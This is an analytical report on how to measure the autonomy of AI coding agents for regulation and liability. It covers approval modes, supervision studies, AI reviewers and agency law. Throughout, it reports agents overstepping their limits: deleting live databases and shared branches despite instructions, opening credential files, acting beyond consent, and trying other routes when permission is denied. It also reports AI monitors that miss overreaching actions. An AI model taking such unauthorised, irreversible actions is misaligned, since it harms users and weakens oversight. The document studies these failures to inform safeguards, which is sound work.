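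The word "agentic" has more than one meaning. Lassiter and Bent consider a system more agentic the more characteristics of an agent it has and the more strongly it has them. According to the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does*, "agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up complex work and pursue it over long periods. The retailer's coding agent, which works alone, might be highly agentic by Lassiter and Bent's definition without being "agentic AI" in the OECD's sense.

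There is less agreement on levels. Lassiter and Bent set out four autonomy scales and sort the main approaches by whether they grade the agent's performance of tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) take the first approach, adapting the driving levels into a scale that runs from automating a single task to performing every task without oversight. Their level 4 agent can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, much like a level 4 car within its operational design domain.

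Some labels mean different things on different scales. The "consultant" is the AI at level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale, but the user at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale. "Collaborator" is level 3 on the Morris scale and level 2 on the Feng scale. A contract that promised a "level 3 consultant agent" would therefore be ambiguous.

Confusion over "fully autonomous" is the most serious, because Mitchell and colleagues want to stop people developing such agents. Lassiter and Bent write that none are yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues had already listed Voyager and The AI Scientist at level 5 in June 2025. Under the Hugging Face scale, every coding agent qualifies. Depending on the definition, a ban on "fully autonomous agents" could therefore cover no existing agents, a few research projects, or a tool that programmers use every day.

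In their compendium, Lassiter and Bent divide what makes a system an agent into five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Each dimension has its own tests. They discuss tool use under the first, breadth of tasks under the second and freedom from human intervention under the third. These correspond roughly to access, breadth and control in Interface's scale, so the scale's single grade draws on three separate areas of research.

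Users would benefit from clearer terms. In a study that Lassiter and Bent describe, Shome and colleagues (2026) found that people were unsure what agents could do and when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not predict how far the agent would go, a problem the researchers called "prompt gambling". A level might reassure these users if it specified what the agent would do without asking them, but most of the scales specify this only in part.

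### One scale or several

The strongest practical argument for a single ordered scale is that people will use it. An insurer can put five levels on a form, and a purchasing department can tell suppliers to stay below level 4. A judge may find a number easier to work with than a technical description of permissions and prompts, if someone explains what the number measures.

The scales are also starting to provide a useful shared language. Liu and colleagues used Feng and colleagues' five levels in their own risk scheme, so anyone who knows one can follow that part of the other. But they briefly describe level 5 as letting the user only monitor the agent, and they don't mention the off switch. After an accident, a lawyer would want to know whether the user could have stopped the agent. Liu and colleagues also cite the driving levels as proof that regulation can be based on a scale, but that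 example looks less encouraging now that Britain has decided to legislate without them.

Interface expects levels to encourage developers to build in control points. This is plausible, but the changes that lower an agent's grade depend on what the scale measures. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a developer can lower the grade by having the agent ask the user more questions. On the Hugging Face scale, the developer would have to replace free-form code with prewritten functions. On Interface's own scale, narrowing the agent's access would also lower the grade.

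In the deletion case, a prewritten function that archived tables would have made the mistake reversible, whereas another approval prompt might have changed nothing. The incentive argument therefore supports grading agents by what they can do at least as strongly as grading them by how often they ask for approval. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven laws and policy frameworks, warns more generally of regulatory safe harbours for the architectural decisions that determine whether an agent causes harm. A low autonomy level could become such a safe harbour if it excused a company from checking which passwords an agent can find.

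Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to earn money independently as a warning sign. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 5 agent might do this alone, while a level 4 agent could not because it needs someone's consent at one point. Despite their different levels, the two agents pose similar risks if a user can give that consent with a click.

The alternative is to grade several variables separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose "agentic profiles" that cover autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The OECD suggests that future classifications could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. Under either approach, the calculator agent would score high on autonomy and low on its effects, with no need to average the two scores.

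Profiles are harder to turn into rules. Four variables with five grades each allow 625 combinations, too many for a legislature to write a separate duty for each. But a rule can target the combination that matters. For example, a regulator could require extra safeguards for any agent that can permanently change other people's data without approval. The rule would cover the retailer's coding agent with approval switched off, but not the calculator agent. This kind of rule works only if the assessor has recorded approval, reach and reversibility separately, because their individual contributions cannot be determined from a combined grade.

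## Approval and supervision as measures of autonomy

A person can control a software agent while it works by approving each action beforehand or by supervising it, which means watching and interrupting when something looks wrong. Most autonomy scales for agents depend on one or both of these methods. Agent products offer them as settings, and during 2026 researchers measured how people use the settings and how many mistakes they catch.

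### The settings a user meets

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a permission mode that determines what it can do without asking. The product's documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, describes these main ones:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and little else | Approves most edits, commands and network access |
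| Accept edits | Also create, change, move and delete files in its working folder | Approves most other commands |
| Plan | Explore the code and write a plan | Approves, edits or rejects the plan |
| Auto | Most things, once a second AI model has reviewed them | Can watch and interrupt |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything | Can watch and interrupt |

A user in manual mode can also give the agent standing permission for some actions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists "Yes, and don't ask again" as one answer to a prompt, and users can write similar rules into a settings file. Some of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with "python" also allows Python programs that delete files, send data to a stranger or start other programs.

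According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for commands by June 2026, and many of those rules allowed almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs across products, warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the user trusts. An assessor who looked only at the mode would see "manual" and grade the agent as closely controlled, even if a standing rule let it run any program it wrote.

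Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate controls for approval and access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that a sandbox limits which files and networks the agent's commands can use, while an approval policy determines when the agent must ask before going beyond those limits. A user could set the approval policy to "never" and the sandbox to read-only. On a scale based on the user's role, that agent would rank near the top because it never asks for approval, even though it cannot change any files.

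### How one session moves through several levels

Suppose the retailer's engineer starts a Claude Code session in plan mode. The agent reads the database code and proposes a way to remove old test data. The engineer approves the plan and picks the option to continue in auto mode. Twenty minutes later, when the agent starts on the database itself, the engineer uses a keyboard shortcut to switch to manual mode and approves 30 commands one at a time. The next prompt has an option to approve the command and switch back to auto mode, and the engineer chooses it.

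On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent was at around level 4 while the engineer was approving commands and close to level 5 while it ran in auto mode. The model, the task and the password were the same throughout. If the agent deleted the customer tables just after the last switch to auto mode, an average level for the session would be misleading, because the engineer approved dozens of commands but not the deletion. A court would need to know which mode was on when the agent made that tool call.

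Even a complete log could record an approval that the engineer never meant to give, because the key combination that switches modes also approves a plan if the plan's approval prompt is open.

Deployers can limit this switching. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, sessions start in manual mode by default, though users can still switch.

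An agent's autonomy also depends on who is using it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, who rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, differences between activities explained only 2.1%, and most of the rest was unexplained. The sample was not representative, but the large gap suggests that a regulator could not infer an agent's autonomy level from the kind of work it does.

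A regulator also could not easily ask users for an agent's autonomy level. Wu and colleagues had planned to use Feng and colleagues' five roles in their questionnaire, but people who tried it out found the roles difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers replaced the roles with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

### Approval and interruption in real use

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that Claude Code was working alone for longer. The study used complete Claude Code sessions and, for agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, individual tool calls that Anthropic could not reliably link into sessions. Privacy constraints kept staff from reading the data, so they had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, classify it.

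Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

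Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when it goes wrong. If so, an experienced user's agent ranks as more autonomous on any scale that counts approvals, even though the user may have just as much control over it.

That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may just have taken a while to change a setting they disliked. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

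Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed. Similarly, in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

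The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. A developer could change this behaviour by retraining the model, without altering any setting visible to the user. Auto mode already encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, so switching to it reduces these questions as well as requests for approval.

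In the data on other companies' agents, some human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, a company might check its agent's work afterwards, where Anthropic could not see it.

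### Risk and autonomy scores

Claude also scored 998,481 tool calls from other companies' agents for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Some of the groups that scored highest on one scale scored low on the other.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated health checks on computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
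| Cryptocurrency trades made for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieval of patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A rule that became stricter with autonomy alone would restrict the health checks most, although they could do almost no damage, and would restrict the agent that handles medical records much less.

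Anthropic picked these groups from the extremes, so they do not show that risk generally falls as autonomy rises. The group of agents hiding backdoors in software to steal access keys scored high on both, with 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, although Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. The scores are rough because they depend on Claude's general judgment, and they work better for comparing actions than as measurements. Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions, including the trades, were real or simulated.

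Most of the actions were fairly safe. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

Claude gave a low autonomy score to an agent that seemed to be following explicit instructions and a high score to one that acted independently. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how specific an agent's instructions were. It does not measure approval, so an agent could score 8 even if a person approved everything it did.

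Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also measures autonomy without counting approvals. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts mostly cover commands and edits, so people who respond to them are checking the kind of decision they usually leave to the agent.

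### What approval catches

Users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August the figure had risen to 97%. The acceptance rate alone does not show whether users have stopped reading the prompts or read every one and accept most because the agent mostly proposes harmless actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do not agree to everything. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

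Telling the two explanations apart requires counting how many bad commands people accept. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in the session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

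These testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose by clicking "approve". An engineer working on a live database might well read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes did not change. However, testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

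In Wu and colleagues' survey of working developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands, reading files that contain passwords and changing live systems. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Reviewing code does not protect against a command that deletes a database table, because the deletion may leave no trace in the code.

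Developers who gave their agents more autonomy in an activity also tended to approve the remaining requests without close review more often. This pattern appeared in 48 of 77 comparisons between an activity and a type of action. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests without close review.

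Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the most sensitive types of action without scrutiny. This suggests that people check more carefully when they have something concrete to look at, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that the typical prompt in products on the market shows only a raw command on a single line.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. In one case, the agent requested permission to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

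The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. They also said their decisions depended on whether they could undo an action, so a prompt that stated whether the action was reversible would help. Refusing a prompt may achieve less than they expect, because agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. If the retailer's engineer refuses to let an agent delete a table, the agent might propose emptying it instead, and the engineer would have to recognise that the two commands have the same result.

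Separate approvals can also add up to something nobody would have approved as a whole, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses. An engineer might let an agent copy a list of customers' home addresses into a shared folder, and later let it make that folder public so a designer can fetch product photographs. Each request looks reasonable, but together they publish the customers' addresses.

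### What supervision catches

A person can supervise an agent without being prompted, but only by paying attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", in which people supervise a machine that has taken over routine work but get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later experiments found that people monitor reliable automation less closely. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which attributed complacency to people paying less attention to whatever the machine is handling.

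In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills could check a coding agent's work. Each person used the agent to write six short functions. Two of these contained a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks provided. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functionality.

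The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. When they missed one, they rated their confidence that their solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but often that check could not have exposed the defect.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases across the tasks, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

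A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an agent that is nearly always right would be the hardest kind to supervise.

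People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and went a larger share of that time without typing. A company that measured supervision by counting clicks and messages could therefore rate its best supervisors poorly. Experience with agents did not predict who would catch the defects, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%.

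The tasks were short, and participants checked finished code rather than deciding whether to stop an agent mid-task. That decision is probably harder, because the agent keeps working while the supervisor thinks.

Better displays do not necessarily make human supervision more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. In a legal dispute, such a display could make a supervisor look better informed without making the agent any safer.

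*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. This avoids a stream of tiny decisions and makes it easier to see how the actions relate. Batch review suits code changes, which a programmer can reject afterwards, but deleting a table or sending an email would take effect before anyone saw the batch.

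### When the approver is another AI

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for Claude Code on most subscription plans. In this mode a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan where it is available, unless an organisation or user has chosen otherwise. OpenAI offers a similar option for Codex. Its *Auto-review* explains that the agent keeps the same sandbox and approval policy, and that only the reviewer of its requests changes.

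The autonomy level then depends on how a scale defines approval. The level stays the same if the scale measures whether the agent needs permission before crossing a boundary, but rises if it measures what the user does. It rose for this reason on Feng and colleagues' scale when the engineer switched to auto mode. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, which sets out a scale from a working programmer's point of view, discusses the same arrangement below level 2, the level at which people hand over a bounded task and mostly stay out of it.

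A higher level of autonomy may also come with less danger. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer blocked more than six times as many of the dangerous commands as the human testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of work people were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

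Approval is also useful to a court because a person who approves an action can later be asked why. An AI reviewer may catch more mistakes than a tired engineer, but, like the agent, it cannot owe anyone a duty. Tracing would still require someone to understand what the reviewer lets through. The developer supplies the reviewer and turns it on by default, the company decides whether to leave it on, and the engineer may not know it exists. In the deletion case, it would be hard to blame the engineer for approving a command that only another program had checked.

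The same applies to supervision. An AI supervisor can watch every step of a hundred agents overnight without a lapse in attention, but a company could call those agents "supervised" when no person was awake to take responsibility for them. It makes more sense to class AI reviewers and supervisors with the sandbox, as safeguards that a regulator can test, than to count them as human approval or supervision. The record for each tool call would then show whether a person, a program or nobody had reviewed it.

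### How both measures do on the five tests

Approval is easier for an outsider to verify than supervision. Software can store the text of each prompt, the answer and the time, although only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Such a log is proof that somebody clicked, but not that they read the prompt. Supervision usually leaves no record unless the supervisor interrupts, so the log looks the same whether the supervisor watched closely for an hour and saw nothing wrong or was away the whole time.

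Neither measure is stable, but a company can at least lock its approval settings, while it cannot ensure that an employee keeps paying attention. Car makers use cameras to check that drivers are watching the road, and Dissanayake and colleagues tried something similar with eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

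Approval identifies a person who had a chance to stop the harm, which is useful to a court, but the developer and the company partly determine how good that chance was. Supervision identifies the right person only if the harm happens slowly enough for that person to stop it. An engineer might stop an agent that is wrongly archiving tables over three hours, but a command that deletes them can finish before the engineer has read it.

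The earlier example assumed that an engineer approving commands on a live database would catch nine mistakes out of ten, which left an expected harm of $1,000 a run. An engineer who caught 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, would leave $8,640. At the 5% rate seen after many prompts, the expected harm would be $9,500, compared with $10,000 with no approval. Moving the agent to the scratch copy would cut it to $2 even if nobody approved anything. Real engineers may do better than the testers, but they would have to catch nearly every mistake for approval to reduce harm as much as limiting the agent's reach.

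Approval is also easy to game, because adding prompts takes little effort. If attention fades with each prompt, extra prompts for harmless actions make people more likely to miss a prompt for a dangerous one. Supervision is even easier to claim, since a company only has to put a log and a stop button on a screen and assign somebody to watch it.

Testing the staff who approve commands would be harder to game than counting approval prompts. A company could plant fake dangerous commands among the real requests, as Anthropic did, and report how many its staff refused. Staff who knew about the tests might read more carefully, and the results would show whether approval worked with the company's own prompts and workload.

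## How specific the instructions are as a measure of autonomy

A person controls an agent through the wording of its task before it starts, as well as through approval and supervision once it is working. The less the request specifies, the more the agent has to decide, and some researchers treat this discretion as a separate component of autonomy.

### Why vague goals count as a mark of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic. One is underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told specifically how. The others are acting on the world without a person in between, pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over a long period. The paper gives the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses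 the papers and takes the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

The idea has roots in principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another that has different information and incentives. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but they don't count as agents because their actions affect only the product they are making. They also stress that calling a system an agent shifts no moral responsibility away from people. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopted the same four characteristics. Interface lists underspecified goals as one feature of an agent's autonomy.

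This definition describes what a system can handle, so it rates the system's autonomy the same for every request. To apply it to a particular incident, an assessor would have to list the choices that affected the outcome and count how many the instructions specified. In the deletion case there were at least four: which server to work on, which login to use, which tables to remove, and whether to archive or delete them. "Remove unused test data" left all four to the agent. A request naming the test server and three tables would have specified two of them.

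### Goals, steps and limits

An instruction can be specific about the goal (the result and the things it applies to), the steps for reaching it, or the limits on what the agent may touch. Chan and colleagues define underspecification mostly in terms of the steps, which may matter least in the deletion case.

If the engineer had named three tables to delete, the agent would not have had to judge which tables were unused, and the customer records would probably have survived. But companies often create a test database by copying the live one, so both may contain tables with the same names. An instruction that names the tables but not the server still leaves the agent to work out which database is meant, and it could delete the live tables.

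The engineer could instead have written a procedure telling the agent to take the login from the working folder, connect, delete every table with "old" in its name, and save a log. The agent would then have had almost nothing to decide, so its autonomy level would have been much lower. It would still have deleted a live table called "customers_old_site", and the retailer would have lost the same kind of records, but the engineer would have been more clearly to blame.

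An instruction can leave the goal vague if it states limits. An engineer who added "use only the test server, and ask before deleting anything" would still let the agent choose the tables and the method, but the live records would be safe as long as the agent followed those limits. An agent may not follow them. In 2025, one from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit limit. A login that works only on the test server would protect the live records even if the agent ignored its instructions.

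Counting the choices that the instructions leave open would therefore rank the agent with the vague goal and firm limits as more autonomous than the one following the engineer's bad procedure, although the first agent is much less dangerous.

### Two requests that went wrong

Anthropic has published examples adapted from an internal log it keeps of its agents' misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and it may have one copy on the programmer's own machine and another on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

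In the other example, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looked up the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

The branch request is vague. It doesn't specify what counts as old, which copies to include, or whether cleaning up means deleting, and a new colleague could easily have misread it. "Cancel my job" is much less vague. If the user had only one job running, the request had one correct reading, and the agent could probably have found it by checking who owned each job. If the user had three running, checking could not have shown which one the user meant, so the agent needed to ask. Whether the instruction is complete depends on how many jobs the user has running, which is a problem for any measure based on the text alone.

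Interface asks whether, in cases like these, the user should have worded the request more carefully or the developer should have built an agent that copes with ambiguity. When an action is hard to undo, it seems more reasonable to expect this of the developer. Answering a question from the agent would have taken each user a few seconds. The users also could not have known that the agent was choosing between several candidates, while the developer could have made it stop whenever this happened.

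Anthropic applies a stricter rule in Claude Code's auto mode, where the AI model that reviews actions treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. The rule is workable because the model does not review routine actions, such as reading files and editing the project's own code.

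Even so, the reviewer often misjudges what a user has agreed to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which agents had exceeded what their users wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not mentioned overwriting the shared copy of the project's history.

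### What agents do when something is missing

Earlier coding agents rarely asked questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 reports of software problems and found that the models tested went ahead without asking unless the prompt told them to interact. When interaction was required, performance improved by up to 74%. Only two of the six models were good at telling complete reports from incomplete ones.

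Newer models also benefit greatly from asking clarifying questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best after asking questions, completing 67%. Because the agents were instructed to clarify important details, the results don't show whether they would have asked questions on their own.

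Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well agents judge when to ask for missing information. They took 300 tasks and removed, obscured or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each, so that many of the gaps became apparent only partway through the work. The agents could use a tool to question a simulated person. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 91% of tasks with full information, but on only 39% when it had to decide when to ask. Its questions covered 61% of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions covered 14%, and its success rate fell from 86% to 5%. All four models tested did worse on software engineering tasks.

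How an agent handles a gap in its instructions depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and surrounding software on 48 tasks, each written in one complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. "Context" in the table means information such as which files or data sources to use.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Stayed within the intended limits | Did both | Asked a question |
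|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

An agent with no clear goal usually fails to finish, which somebody notices, but an agent with no stated limits finishes about as often as usual, so the user may see nothing wrong. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, which put agents that stopped to ask at a disadvantage. But Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised compliance in the last row only to about 9%, because the agents rarely asked.

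The standard used in that row is harsh on the agents, since the researchers judged them by limits that nobody had told them about and gave them tools that made those limits easy to break. A person couldn't obey a rule they had no way to guess either, but some of these limits were guessable. In all three runs of a task to create a storage area, the agent opened a file of master credentials, which it had not needed when it had the full instructions.

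An unclear target also reduces agents' accuracy more than an unclear action. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions, differing only in wording, of each of 69 requests for routine technical work such as deleting old branches. When the request identified its target exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. That fell to 9% when the request used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Making the intended action less clear lowered the rate less, from 51% to 29%. Agents were barely more cautious when the wording placed the work on a shared or live system, acting in 64% of those runs and 65.5% of the others.

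The agents in that study ran with approval switched off and mostly used small models that newer ones have overtaken, so the error rates probably overstate how often the best current agents go wrong. The differences in how often the agents asked are more useful. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in up to 44.5%. The rate also varied with the surrounding product, as Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding agent.

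*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating limits more directly. The researchers gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions, identical except for a passage setting out what the user had consented to. Without that passage, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0–4% to 16–21%, depending on the model. The effect may be much smaller in general. For the one model they checked on a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways, it shrank from 17 percentage points to less than 3. The choice of product made a bigger difference than the passage. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents overstepped in 28% of runs in Claude Code and 1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask whether to continue.

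### How agency law fills the gaps

The law of agency, which applies when one person (the principal) authorises another to act on their behalf, already deals with the consequences of vague instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the main kinds of authority. Express authority is what the principal actually grants. Implied authority covers what the circumstances suggest, including the agent's position, custom, and whatever is reasonably incidental to the express grant. Apparent authority, often called ostensible authority in English law, arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably rely on the agent having authority, even if the principal granted none.

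Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, illustrate implied authority with an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss doesn't say how, and the assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The legal test is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the boss had agreed to such a choice, which is probably the case given the urgency. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares authority to a software specification, but one that the law expects to be incomplete.

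The same test works for software. "Remove unused test data" expressly allows an agent to delete test data, and implicitly allows whatever is needed to find it on the test server. It does not allow the agent to open a live database with a password the engineer never mentioned, because no competent assistant would think the engineer wanted that. The branch incident is a closer case, because custom might supply the authority if the team regularly cleared out old branches on the server. In the "cancel my job" case, a user who has no right to cancel a colleague's job can hardly authorise an agent to do it.

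Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. If the retailer let an agent order stock through its account for months, a supplier could argue that the retailer must honour an order nobody wanted. This rule would not help the customers in the deletion case, because they lost their records without relying on the agent's authority.

### When the agent is not a person

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A program does not fit this definition because it is not a person and cannot consent. The test for implied authority considers both what the agent believed and what it could reasonably have believed, and a court could apply only the second part to software.

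The larger difficulty is that a program has no money to pay damages. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals often try to escape liability by arguing that the agent went beyond its authority. The victim can still sue a human agent, who is liable for exceeding that authority, but if the agent is software, the victim could have nobody to sue unless some other rule makes the developer or the deployer pay.

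Scholars disagree about how much of agency law to apply to AI agents. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that instructions are inevitably incomplete, so AI agents will have to interpret them and use discretion much as human agents do. He expects rules similar to those on human discretion to develop for AI agents. Desai and Riedl think that applying agency law directly is a mistake, because software is not a worker to be managed through incentives and penalties. They would use the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, partly through technical means such as restricting the interfaces an agent can use to reach other systems. They would also train models to put the user's interests first, as a human agent's duty of loyalty requires.

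Desai and Riedl have the better case on prevention. But an agent with a login restricted to the test server could still delete a test table that a colleague needed, and someone would then have to decide whether the engineer's instructions allowed the deletion. A court could borrow a test from agency law and ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood the request to allow, without treating the software as one. It could then decide separately which person or company should pay.

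### How the measure does on the five tests

An outsider can verify instructions more easily than supervision, because the request usually exists in writing before the agent starts. Judging how specific the request is is harder, because the assessor needs to know what else the agent could see. Sources such as the list of running jobs, the project's standing instructions and the earlier conversation might have supplied details missing from the request.

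The measure also changes with every message, and each answered question makes the task more specific. A regulator cannot grade a product by requests that nobody has written yet, but it could test how the product handles vague ones, as Ji and colleagues did. That would measure the system, as Chan and colleagues originally intended. The regulator would have to test the complete product, since the same model asked questions three times as often in one coding agent as in another.

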